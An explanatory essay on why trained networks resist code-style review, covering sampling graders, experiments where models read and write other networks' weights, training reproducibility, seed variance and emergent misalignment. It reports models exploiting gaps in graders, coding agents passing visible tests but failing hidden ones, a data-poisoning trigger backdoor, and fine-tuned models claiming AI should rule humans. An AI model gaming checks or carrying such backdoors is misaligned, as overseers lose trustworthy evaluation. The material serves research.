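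Another objection is that people can measure a learned part well enough by sampling, without understanding it. This works well for the language filter, because anyone who knows English can see whether it classified a page correctly. A reviewer could read 1,000 random pages from the web data in about 44 hours. If 0.3% of all pages were bad, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%, so a clean sample is good evidence that fewer than 0.3% are bad.

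But 0.3% of 3.15 billion pages is more than nine million. A kind of page that occurs once in a million would appear about 3,150 times in the data, and the sample would have a 0.1% chance of including even one. Sampling can also show people which pages the classifier prefers, but they still have to decide whether those pages count as high quality.

Sampling has a further problem for graders, because reinforcement learning changes a model's answers in ways that raise their scores, while a web page stays the same whatever score it gets. A judge might agree with people on 98 of 100 answers before training. If it scored the other two too highly, training will produce more answers like them, and the early sample will no longer represent what the judge is scoring. Reviewers would have to keep sampling during the run, especially among the highest-scoring answers.

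Models can exploit gaps in unit tests in the same way. But when someone finds a gap, they can close it with a new test that anyone can read. Fixing a reward model requires new comparisons and more training, and fixing a rubric judge requires new wording that may also change its other scores. After either fix, reviewers have to start sampling again.

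## Model weights and attempts to read or write them like code

When a filter or grader contains a trained network, reviewers have to sample its decisions, because the surrounding code doesn't determine them. The finished model is also a trained network, usually the largest in the chain. Its weights have a fixed meaning but don't meet the other three conditions for reviewable code, even when pasted into a Python file.

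Developers set weights through training, and nobody has stated what any single weight should be. A reviewer also can't trace the effect of changing one weight from 0.031 to 0.05. Each unit in a layer computes a sum using its own weights, and in most networks it takes input from every unit in the previous layer. t3n's *OpenAI öffnet die Black Box* explains that training spreads even simple concepts over many units, and that one unit can represent several concepts at once. Changing one weight can therefore shift many answers slightly, and people have to run the model to find out which.

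In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that a language model can read, edit and write another network's weights directly, without training that network. They call this weight-space programming. If this worked for any network, a reviewer could have a model translate the weights into an explanation, and developers could edit weights the way programmers edit code.

### Naming, repairing and writing small networks

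Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT printed the weights of small networks as rows of numbers, gave them to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and asked about them in plain language. They described the experiments in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, on 2 November, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) lists their figures and repeats the experiments with Claude Opus 5.5.

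Four of the networks had learned simple games on a small grid by reinforcement learning. Astra correctly named them as Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway, without tools or a list of candidates. It also recognised which of three image-generating networks drew circles, which drew squares and which drew triangles. But when given two versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google language model, Astra failed in all four attempts to identify from the weights alone which one flattered its users. It succeeded with all three pairs it saw when the models were run on prompts it had written and it could see which earlier words they drew on.

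For the writing test, Astra received the rules and source code of three games from MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games. It had to reply with all the weights of a network to play each game, without training or testing anything. The Breakout network has 20,486 weights. Within days, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London repeated the test. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reports their scores. The table compares these with the MIT results and with the scores of networks that the MIT researchers trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method.

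| Game | Astra at MIT | Astra, repeated by Goworek and colleagues | PPO, 100 million steps | PPO, 500 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517 | 514, 550 and 307 | 16 | 25 |
| Seaquest | 53 | 26 | 6 | 89 |
| Asterix | 53 | 66 | 26 | 55 |

Networks trained for longer beat Astra's original network clearly on Seaquest and narrowly on Asterix. The Breakout comparison also makes Astra look better than it should, because the trained networks were probably weak. Goworek and colleagues cite another team that reached 679 on Breakout by tuning PPO, though that team may have scored the game differently.

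Takehi and colleagues also had Astra repair a network that drove a simulated car into a ramp, where the car stalled. Astra changed 3.5% of the network's 171,664 weights in one reply, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes. The largest network Astra wrote plays Go on a small board and has about 1.5 million weights.

### The edit that stopped Qwen repeating itself

The best-known experiment used Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with about 800 million weights. It solved only 7.9% of MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. According to *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), a Russian news report, 93% of the model's responses hit the 32,768-token limit because it kept repeating the same reasoning, often without reaching an answer.

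Astra could load the weights in Python and run Qwen on practice problems for a fixed number of passes. It traced the repetition to a pattern that layers 15 and 19 wrote into the hidden state, the list of numbers that each layer adds to and later layers read. Researchers call such a pattern a direction. Astra subtracted this direction from 64 columns of weights in each of the two layers, which changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model.

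The idea is easy to follow with a hidden state of two numbers. Suppose the unwanted direction is (0.6, 0.8) and one column of weights writes (2, 1). The amount of the direction in that column is

2×0.6 + 1×0.8 = 2

Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) from the column leaves (0.8, −0.6), and now the amount is

0.8×0.6 − 0.6×0.8 = 0

The column still writes everything else it wrote before.

After the edit, 33.1% of Qwen's answers hit the limit, down by about 60 percentage points, and its score on MATH-500 was 48.1%, up by about 40 points. Qwen could evidently solve many of these problems before the edit but rarely finished an answer. Its score also rose from 21.0% to 62.3% on IFEval, which tests instruction following and has little to do with maths. Gemma 3 270M, which seldom repeats itself, didn't improve when Astra tried to edit it, because ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra have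 no single cause that a local edit could remove.

When Kundu gave Claude the same task, Claude changed how the model turns its final scores for each token into probabilities, instead of editing layers 15 and 19. A token's probability is proportional to e raised to its score, so two tokens with scores of 4 and 2 have probabilities of 88% and 12%. Halving both scores changes these to 73% and 27%. Claude's edit shrank the scores in this way, which makes a model stuck in a loop more likely to leave it. The edit also changed the scores of the word "Wait" and of the marker that ends the reasoning. With 50 passes of practice problems, Claude raised the MATH-500 score from 6.7% to 58.1%.

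Kundu then tested the shrinking alone and got about 21%, roughly a third of the gain. On IFEval, the shrinking alone accounted for nearly all of the gain. Adjusting the temperature setting when running the model has the same effect without changing the weights.

A reviewer could check part of such an edit. Astra's subtraction would fit in a few lines of code plus the direction, and a reader could confirm that the code removes only that direction. Finding out whether the removal helps, and what else it changes, requires test runs, as with a new learning rate. Two models also fixed the same fault with unrelated edits, which suggests that a successful edit is weak evidence of having found the cause.

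Several critics, whose objections Goworek and colleagues summarise, objected more to how these results were presented than to the results themselves. Matthew Honnibal pointed out that the post's phrase about reading weights "natively" covers very different set-ups. Only three experiments used raw weights alone, while every experiment on a language model used Python, and the one on Qwen also ran the model. Curtis Pyke found that the Qwen gain shrinks sharply under other sampling settings, which is consistent with Kundu's test. Takehi and colleagues also ran most conditions only once and did not test their more speculative ideas, such as finding backdoors in models or letting models improve themselves.

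Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thought Astra was doing ordinary "old school" analysis of networks surprisingly well, and saw nothing spooky in it. Fazl Barez of Oxford University told the Hindustan Times that Astra had probably gained the ability by learning from people's earlier experiments.

### How Astra's Breakout network works, and how two models read it back

To check whether Astra had simply memorised a Breakout network, Goworek and colleagues asked it for networks that play two altered versions of the game, one with left and right swapped and one with the board upside down. Astra's network for the standard game scored 0.5 and 0.0 on these versions. The networks it wrote for them averaged 515, about the same as its score on the standard game, so Astra must have worked from the source code it received.

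The weights it wrote are very different from trained ones. Only 815 of the 20,486 are nonzero, and only 6 of the 32 units in the first layer have any effect. The weights leading into the second layer are in the hundreds, up to 1,000. In a network trained with PPO, nearly all weights are nonzero, their median size is 0.08, and the largest is below 9.

Large weights can make a unit behave like an if-statement, as a made-up example shows. Suppose ten inputs mark the column where the ball will land, with a 1 in that column and 0 elsewhere, and ten more mark the paddle's column in the same way. The first ten have weights 1 to 10, and the others −1 to −10. If the ball will land in column 7 and the paddle is in column 4, the sum is 7 − 4 = 3. With all the weights 200 times larger, the sum is 600. The unit then applies an S-shaped function that levels off at 1 and −1, so it outputs 1 whenever the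 ball will land to the right of the paddle, −1 whenever it will land to the left, and 0 when the paddle is in the right place. If the original weights were instead multiplied by 0.08, the sum would be 0.24 and the output about 0.24, a graded value that later units would have to process further.

Goworek and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra separately translate the finished network back into Python. Each agent had the network's weights and layout, the rules and the game's source code. They could analyse the weights in Python, but their instructions forbade running any part of the network or simulating the game. Claude took about six minutes and Astra about four.

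Both Python programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the researchers tested, and both matched its average score of 502.9 over 1,000 games. The two programs also show the same network design. Two units follow the ball's direction, and four others calculate the column where it will land, allowing for rebounds from the sides. The second layer then steers the paddle to that column. No weight connects the bricks to the moves. Astra had described the same design when it wrote the network.

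Claude and Astra also decompiled weaker Breakout networks written by three other models, including a network that scored only 1 point, and the programs reproduced the networks' mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol can't yet write a strong Breakout network, but it decompiled Astra's correctly.

The researchers worked for only three days. Claude and Astra wrote most of the code, and nobody has independently reviewed it. The researchers do not report trying to decompile a network that had learned Breakout through training.

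### Handwritten digits and the limits of reading

Breakout suits this method because a few rules are enough to play it well, but nobody has a short list of rules for recognising a handwritten 9. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network for MNIST, a standard set of scanned digits, again in one reply, without tools or seeing the images. Its three networks got 55.7%, 47.2% and 46.0% of the test images right, compared with about 10% for guessing.

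Astra built detectors for strokes, loops and patches of ink and matched them against several imagined versions of each digit. This worked well for 0 and 1 but badly for 9, which Astra's networks recognised only 17% to 23% of the time. A much simpler method, which compares each image with the average image of every digit and picks the closest, got 82.0% right. It needs example images but very little design work. A network with the same layout as Astra's, trained on 60,000 images, got 96.7% right.

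Attempts to read weights ran into a similar limit. Goworek and colleagues confirmed that Astra can identify which game a network plays from its weights, and that shuffling the weights reduces its accuracy to chance. But much of the answer is visible in the first layer. Each weight there corresponds to a known board square and kind of object. If that kind of object never appears on that square during training, the weight gets no gradient and keeps its small starting value. Sean Goedecke, another critic, showed that a few lines of code turn the layer into a map of where objects appear, on which a person can easily spot Breakout's paddle along the bottom row.

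The researchers trained networks on three new games to test whether Astra could detect more than this map. In one version of Whac-A-Mole, the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing to do nothing. Astra identified the nine holes and the game in all three runs, but wrongly reported that the player collected moles by stepping on them. In another game, an asteroid falls towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra described the layout well but never identified the ship as the source of the bullets, and it labelled the game Frogger. When the researchers tampered with small language models, Astra often identified the tampered model but never described its behaviour.

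Two other audits found the same pattern. In Kundu's study, Claude identified real structure in all 15 runs, such as the part of a small language model that copies earlier text. But when asked what language the models had trained on, it answered "English" in all 15, whether or not that was right. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, concluded that an LLM reading weights mostly combines local arithmetic with prior expectations about familiar datasets, rather than tracing the computation through the network.

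### Game rules compiled into networks

Goworek and colleagues suspected that a language model that writes weights is really translating a program. Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, tested this on a larger scale, with 20 families of unpublished puzzle games. Language models received a game's source code, but not the levels held out for testing, and had to return either the 57,289 weights of a fixed network or a Python program that plays the game.

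The best model's networks solved unseen levels in 56% of attempts. The Python programs of the four strongest models solved them in 97% to 100%, and the gap was wider on harder games. The same network, trained on the levels shown to the models, succeeded in 11% or less. Lehmann notes that this comparison is a little unfair to training, because the language models could read the rules and training used only a few levels.

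Lehmann also let the models design their own networks, and the four strongest then solved 68% to 90%. Of the numbers in these networks, 93% were exactly zero, and 90% of the rest were small integers or powers of two. He calls them "programs in network form". When the models wrote ordinary numerical code under the same limits on loops and computing, it solved 91%, against 79% for the networks. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026), language models that were free to choose a design for answering multiple-choice science questions also didn't build Transformers. One of their designs beat the best Transformer that the same model had written, with about 1/1,800 as many weights.

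Even if these networks are programs, someone might prefer them to Python files because training can improve a network but not a Python file. Lehmann tested this by continuing to train written weights for the fixed network with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the first update eliminated most of their success. Random changes of the same size did as much damage. He then asked three models for weights that could withstand noise. Two produced weights that tolerated about 10,000 times more, but the first update on those weights was 10 to 100 times larger and ruined them as well.

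Lehmann also kept the best model's designs, replaced the weights with random ones and trained the networks, which then solved only 1%. He cites an earlier result on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. A very small network can run it without mistakes, but networks of that size rarely learn to do so. Training doesn't reliably find a short program even when one exists and would fit in the network.

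Lehmann's rules barred the models from fitting weights to data or searching for them, which favours designs that a writer can work out on paper. He also warns that results may differ for tasks without a compact program.

### Exact addition inside a language model

Writing weights directly can also add a skill to a trained model. In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) had Claude Code write addition into two small Qwen models, which otherwise get long sums wrong. Claude Code could run the models only on numbers of up to 12 digits. In all ten official sessions, the edited model solved every problem in a sealed test with numbers of up to 30 digits. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of practice problems gave the larger model 91.5% accuracy up to 12 digits, 13.0% from 13 to 20, and 0% beyond that.

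The agent left the original weights unchanged and added units and attention heads to existing layers. One version adds 330 units and 90 heads. They find the digits of both numbers in the current column, work out from the neighbouring columns whether there is a carry, and raise the score of the correct digit. A gate multiplies their output by exactly zero unless the prompt has the expected wording. In the session that Rivadeneira Quintero checked most fully, the modified model's predictions were identical to the original's at 1,023,000 positions in unrelated text.

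The agent produced all these weights with Python scripts, and an audit traced every new weight back to the code that computed it. Because the agent made its changes through the scripts, they relate to the weights roughly as source code relates to a compiled binary, and a reviewer would learn from them what the weights are for. The comparison is imperfect because a small numerical search set some of the constants in 21 of the study's 55 official sessions, which also covered multiplication and other tasks. The scripts also rely on how Qwen's own trained layers represent digits, which the agent had to measure.

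The word "exact" needs a qualification that shows what reading adds to testing. The new units look for carries only within a limited number of columns. In the sum

44,444,444 + 55,555,556 = 100,000,000

the last column produces a carry, and each of the other seven adds up to 9 and passes it on. If the units can look back only five columns, the carry never reaches the front of the number. According to the agents' own reports, runs of 5 to 8 such columns can make the model fail, depending on the version.

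The test was unlikely to show this, because two random digits add up to 9 one time in ten, so a run of five such pairs begins at any given column about once in 100,000 times. The 3,000 test problems probably contained no such run, though someone who knows the design can write down a failing sum in a few seconds. Rivadeneira Quintero therefore claims only that the models are exact on the test, not that they have been proved exact on every input.

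The new weights add little usefulness so far, and they respond only to one fixed wording. On a set of word problems with large numbers, even perfect addition and subtraction would raise the larger model's score only from 23.5% to 28.25%.

### A model that edits its own weights

In the experiments so far, a strong model worked on a much weaker one. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) instead had Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, work on itself. It saw its graded answers to practice problems, could read and change its weights in Python, and could run itself up to 20 times per session. The software blocked gradients, optimizers and any overall rescaling that would act like a temperature change.

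The available tool did the subtraction from the Qwen example, with an adjustable strength:

new W = W − α u uᵀ W

where W is a grid of weights, u is the direction and α sets how much of it to remove. With α = 1 the column (2, 1) from the earlier example becomes (0.8, −0.6). With α = 0.5 it becomes (1.4, 0.2), which still writes half as much of the direction as before.

On 490 unseen problems, the best edit raised the model's accuracy by 6.6 points, to 63.8%. At least part of the gain again came from reducing endless repetition, since fewer answers ran out of tokens. In one answer, the unedited model repeated a single sentence 549 times.

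Fan and colleagues present this as a step towards recursive self-improvement and report that accuracy "only rises" over eight sessions. But each session started from the original weights, and in five of the eight the model withdrew its edit. The rise comes from keeping an edit whenever it passed its tests, not from improvements that built on one another. Smaller models in the same family did worse. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit. The 4-billion and 9-billion models broke themselves in testing, and the 9-billion model submitted an edit that took its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

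The edits show that a model can find and weaken a troublesome direction in a network as large as itself, but not that it can read the network, because it chose the edits by comparing answers with and without them. *WeightBench* (2026), a set of tests for this kind of work, found that models could write small control programs into weights from scratch but lacked the precision to patch large language models without "catastrophic collateral damage". These findings matter for whether a rule about reviewable output should allow such edits.

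### Why written weights can be read back

The experiments with written weights all start from a short program for the task, which a person or a model translates into numbers. Another model can translate the numbers back because they encode a program. The Breakout network has 815 weights that matter, and a few rules account for all of them because many follow a simple pattern. The written network is therefore more like a compiled binary than like the weights of a language model, and its writer could provide the program instead. The program would usually be better, since every model that Goworek and colleagues tested scored higher with Python than with weights.

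Trained weights are harder to read as code when nobody knows a short program for the task. Reading the trained digit network this way would require a description of handwriting much shorter than the network and almost as accurate. Astra's attempt to write one reached 50% accuracy. Language is harder still, and no study described here has turned a trained language model, or even a substantial part of one, into a program that behaves the same way.

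The November papers didn't settle whether a network that has learned Breakout through training contains something like the rule about where the ball lands. Its weights are all small and non-zero, so the rule would be spread over thousands of them. Researchers have translated some small trained networks into programs people can follow, so it isn't impossible. But Lehmann's results suggest that training often produces something other than the short program.

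Another possibility is that the short programs exist and readers will get better at finding them. The ability to read and write weights is very new. According to Goworek and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks, while Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, named the right game for 28 of 29. But naming a game is far easier than recovering all its rules, and Astra missed the rules of new games even when it read their layouts well.

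Some developers have stopped looking for a program in such cases. *A Programming Paradigm for Fuzzy Functions*, from the University of Waterloo, Cornell and Harvard, deals with jobs that are hard to capture in clean rules, such as picking out the important lines in a log file. A trained model reads an English description of the job and produces a small set of extra weights for another model. The result runs locally like any other function, but both producing it and running it depend on learned weights. A reviewer can read what the function is meant to do but has to test whether it does.

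### Networks trained to be readable

Another approach is to change the training so that the weights are easier to follow. In 2025 OpenAI presented a weight-sparse Transformer, a language model in which most weights are zero, so most of the possible connections between units are missing. To find what affects a unit, a reader has only a few connections to follow, instead of the thousands there may be in an ordinary network. Concepts should also be less likely to spread over the whole layer.

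The weights of a sparse network still come from training, so nobody has to know beforehand what program the network will implement. This is the main difference from Astra's networks, which are also mostly zero. Astra put its few weights where a strategy required them, while training has to discover which connections are worth keeping. The trained network is therefore left with fewer connections to interpret, but no designer's explanation of what they do.

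Making the model readable greatly reduced its ability. OpenAI researcher Leo Gao estimated that it was at most as capable as GPT-1, the company's 2018 language model, though t3n notes that nobody had compared the two directly. OpenAI hoped to use the model to learn how larger models work and didn't intend it to compete with leading models.

The November experiments could help with that kind of research. Goworek and colleagues suggest using written networks, whose authors can describe every unit, to test methods for interpreting trained ones. Tracr, an older program, already serves this purpose by compiling small programs into Transformer weights. A method that can't recover a known design from such a network is unlikely to find an unknown one in a trained network. Success on Astra's networks would be weaker evidence about how well a method works on trained ones, because Astra's networks have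 few large weights and are much easier to read.

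## Why readable training code leaves the trained model opaque

People can't yet read a trained language model's weights, so a reviewer might hope to learn about the model from the code that produced them. The code is easier to read, and one person could get through all of nanochat in about a working week.

In 2017 Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, published an essay called "Software 2.0". *Data ex machina* (Boykis, 2017) explains that in the older kind of software, a programmer writes explicit instructions. In the newer kind, people specify constraints on the program they want, such as example inputs and outputs, and a computer searches for weights that satisfy them. Karpathy wrote that training "compiles the dataset into the binary". Full Stack Deep Learning's *Andrej Karpathy (Tesla)* (2019), notes on one of his lectures, describes a division of labor in which some programmers label data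 and others maintain the tools around the dataset.

If training were like compiling, the code and data would be the source, and people who had reviewed them would know a good deal about the model. The argument that they wouldn't goes like this:

1. The code, the data and the random seed fix the weights.
2. Being able to compute a result is different from knowing what it will be like.
3. The training code specifies how the weights change, and leaves open what the finished network does.
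4. So reading the code doesn't tell anyone how the model will behave.

The random seed is the number that starts the program's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the text. The numbered steps don't fully establish the conclusion, because people often know what a program will produce without running it. The argument also has to assume that a model's behaviour can't be predicted from its training recipe without running the training. Some properties can be predicted this way, but nobody has found a way to predict others.

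### Training compared with compiling

A compiler has to preserve the meaning of its source. If a program returns the sum of two numbers, the compiler may reorder or drop instructions, but the binary must return the same sum. If the source and binary disagree on even one input, the compiler has a bug. CompCert, a C compiler, has a machine-checked proof that its main translation steps preserve the behavior the source prescribes. Reviewers can therefore read the source and rely on what they learned when they run the binary.

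A dataset doesn't specify the correct output for inputs outside it, so training doesn't have to produce any particular output for them. Suppose the data pair 1 with 2, 2 with 4 and 3 with 6. The rule 2x fits all three examples, and so does 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), because the added term is zero for each of them. For x = 4, the first rule gives 8 and the second gives 14. Most people would call 14 a mistake, but only by assuming a purpose that the data don't contain.

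Training doesn't even reproduce the examples it is given. nanochat's loss of 0.81 bits per byte means that it often predicts the next piece of web text wrongly, which is acceptable because the aim was a chat assistant. A compiler that got most lines roughly right would be useless. Karpathy's comparison of training to compiling was about how programmers' work changes, and it holds up well for that purpose, but it gives no reason to think that a review of the source also covers the trained model.

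### Whether code, data and seed fix the weights

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox et al., 2026) explains that people who follow an open model's published recipe exactly still ordinarily end up with slightly different weights. Chips add up long sums in different orders, so they round differently. Some round once when they multiply and then add, while others round twice. The same seed even produces different random numbers on a CPU, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU.

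Splitting the same computation across a different number of GPUs can change a model's predictions. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran the same language model on two GPUs and on four, with everything else identical. Repeating the two-GPU run gave the same result to the last bit, but moving to four GPUs changed some predictions. The move changed 18 times as many predictions in a 4-bit number format as in bfloat16.

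Differences this small can grow during training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a small image classifier, changed one slightly, and trained both with identical data order and arithmetic. They then tested a blend of the two sets of weights, which would do about as well as either copy if both had arrived at the same solution. Changing even a single weight at the start sharply raised the loss of the blend. The same change 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect, and after the halfway point only very large changes had any effect.

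Networks with different weights can behave identically. Glukhov (2026), in *Position*, points out that swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves a network's outputs unchanged. A layer of 32 units has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ equivalent orderings. Kwok and colleagues tested for this by reordering one copy's units to match the other's as closely as they could. The loss of the blend stayed high, which suggests that the copies had learned different functions, though a better matching method might give a different result.

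Engineers can remove the variation if they accept the overhead. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, replicated the training of an image classifier and of GPT-2 exactly on three types of Nvidia GPU. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn have since made training exactly reproducible for Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights. Their software adds numbers in the same order on every chip. It also computes each random number directly from the seed and a position, so the number doesn't depend on how many machines share the work. Gensyn has published the pretraining data, the code and a copy of the weights from every 100 steps. An auditor can rerun a single step on one consumer machine and compare the result bit for bit, and many auditors together could cover the whole run.

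Rhyner and colleagues found that this method takes 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as ordinary bfloat16 training. Their own method avoids much of the slowdown by checking when rounding can't occur. Chips add up these products in a 32-bit format that holds whole numbers exactly up to about 16.8 million. If all the products in a sum are multiples of one unit and their sizes add up to less than about 16.8 million of those units, the chip never rounds, and the order of addition doesn't affect the answer. This was true of 99.2% of the matrix results they examined, and the system uses exact arithmetic to recompute any that fail the check. AMD and Nvidia chips produced identical weights over 200 steps of training an 8-billion-weight model. On AMD chips, the method lengthened each step by 12% to 60% for the larger inputs. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the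 Chinese company DeepSeek has also made the training of its V4 model deterministic from end to end.

The code, data and seed determine the weights if the code also specifies the arithmetic exactly, which is becoming practical. An auditor can then rerun the training to check where the weights came from. This would expose undisclosed data or an extra training step, but not a fault in the published data. In 2025 Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents could make a model, even one with 13 billion weights, produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. If a published dataset contained such documents, rerunning the training would reproduce the fault exactly.

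### Logical depth and the cost of finding out

A reader who has the code, the data and the seed could in principle work out the weights with a pencil. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so the October run of nanochat needed about

6 × 561 million × 11.2 billion = 3.8 × 10¹⁹ operations

At one operation a second, that is about 1.2 trillion years. Eight graphics processors did it in a matter of hours.

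The computer scientist Charles Bennett devised a measure of this kind of gap, called logical depth. The depth of a string of symbols is the time taken by the fastest program that outputs it, counting only programs at most b symbols longer than the shortest one. The small allowance b, which someone chooses, keeps the measure from depending on a single unusually short program. A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A million random digits are also shallow, because no program for them is much shorter than the digits themselves, and a program that contains the digits can print them directly. A deep string can be produced by a short program, but that program takes a long time to run.

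Whether a model's weights are deep depends on whether the data counts as part of the program that produces them. For the October run, the compressed text took up 24 gigabytes and the weights at most 2.2. A program that stored the weights and printed them would therefore be shorter than the training code with its data, and it would finish almost immediately. By the strict definition, which counts the data, nobody has shown that the weights are deep. But a reviewer already has the data. Given the data, the code needs only 0.36 megabytes to describe at least 1.1 gigabytes of weights, and the only known way to produce the weights from the code and data is hours of training. Nobody has proved that a faster way is impossible.

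Readers can sometimes work out what a program will do without running it, even when the computation is long. A program that adds up the first billion odd numbers performs a billion additions, but a reader who knows that the first n odd numbers add up to n² can write down the answer, 10¹⁸. A reader can't predict a chess program's next move in a difficult position but may be able to tell from the code that it will never make an illegal one. Reviewers of ordinary software constantly reason this way. They can do the same with training code as long as the question is about the training run, such as how many steps it will take, when the learning rate will fall, or whether the held-out text could leak into the training data.

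Answering questions about the finished model requires a different kind of shortcut, which finishing the computation doesn't provide. Someone who had spent the trillion years on it would have 561 million numbers that nobody can read. They could then run the model on one question after another, as the developers already do.

The advantage of conventional software over a trained model is that a reader can reason from the code to inputs that nobody has tried. Most conventional programs accept far more inputs than anyone can test, and the coding agents whose programs passed every visible test and failed every hidden one were writing conventional software. Glukhov therefore draws the contrast a little too strongly when he writes that a conventional program is, at least in principle, fully testable, while agreement between two trained models on any set of tested inputs proves nothing about the rest.

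### What the code does determine about the network

Training code reveals part of what the network does, because it includes the network's arithmetic. A reader of nanochat's code knows that the model can only produce the 65,536 pieces of text, or tokens, on its list. The code also fixes how much earlier text the model can use and how much computing each new token takes. These facts hold for every possible setting of the weights, including the random one at the start, so they can't help anyone tell a good model from one that produces gibberish.

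The code also shows which way training pushes the weights. If the grader gives points for correct sums, a reader will expect the model to get better at sums. It is harder to predict how much better it will get and what else will change.

Running one training recipe with different random seeds can test how much of a model's behaviour a reader could possibly foresee. A seed is an arbitrary number, and nobody can tell by looking at it whether 3 will produce a better model than 4. If the resulting models behave differently in some respect, nobody could have predicted that behaviour by reading the recipe.

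In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. They then tested the copies on new photographs of the same kind, on degraded photographs, and on ObjectNet, a collection of objects photographed in unusual settings and from unusual angles.

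| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

If the scores followed a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 copies would be about half a point apart on ordinary images and 11 points apart on pixelated ones. Scores on ordinary images were almost useless for predicting which copies would handle degraded images well. Two copies gave different answers on 16% of the ordinary images and 51% of the ObjectNet ones, although their overall scores were nearly the same.

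D'Amour and colleagues found similar patterns in models closer to practical use. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease differed more on pictures from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test. Copies of a language model fine-tuned to work out whom a pronoun refers to all scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but some relied much more than others on stereotypes about which professions are male.

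These models are old, and the language model among them was built for classification, not for writing text. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with models that continue text, using ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds and rose predictably with size. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, and in both the loss had jumped during training.

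Individual answers were less stable. The researchers measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it settled at about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular options, two models would agree by chance 25% of the time, so a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 25% + 0.5 × 75% = 62.5% of questions. A reader of this recipe could have predicted the score from experience with other sizes, but not which questions the model would get right.

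*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that some of the same models gave to each next token. Early in training, when the models had learned little more than how common each word is, their predictions were very similar. The predictions diverged as the models started to use context, even though the loss kept falling in every run, and later slowly converged again. The larger models converged faster, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. Predictions were similar for words such as "the" but much less similar for rare words, nouns and verbs.

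The seed may still matter less and less as models grow. The largest model in these comparisons is smaller than nanochat's, and training ten copies of a leading model to find out would be expensive. But runs still vary in current work. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reran one fine-tuning recipe with new seeds and found that the results varied about twice as much as the usual error margins suggest.

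### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

Varying the random seed shows how much about the trained model the training recipe does not determine. Fine-tuning experiments show that a recipe can also have a consistent effect that nobody would have expected from reading it.

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known example. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. On a selected set of open questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were hostile or harmful, including claims that AI should rule over humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

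*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control experiment in which Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, and most of the broad effect disappeared. The training loop and the kind of code in the answers were the same in both cases, and only the request around the code differed. A reviewer could have checked every line of the training program without finding that difference.

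The 2026 paper also supports an explanation for broad misalignment. Text written with bad intent in one area is evidence about the kind of author who wrote it, so fine-tuning on it may shift a representation of the author that affects the model's answers on every subject. The researchers looked for such a representation in the model before fine-tuning and found a small set of directions that four unrelated subjects shared. Removing these directions from the hidden state during fine-tuning lowered the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

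Other groups have found the effect less regular. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models on 13 fine-tuning datasets. Some models were much more susceptible than others, with no clear relation to size. Deception increased fairly consistently, while other behaviours changed in different ways, so two models with the same overall rate of misalignment could have different faults. Every model also became less coherent. Each of the 104 combinations had only one run, so some of the variation may come from the random seed.

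*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical. Its researchers could produce misalignment with narrow fine-tuning, but the result depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data. At first, a few well-behaved examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately. After the researchers evened out a surface difference in the data without changing its meaning, the model could again move back and forth between aligned and misaligned behaviour. They suspect that part of the phenomenon reflects quirks of the datasets and tests.

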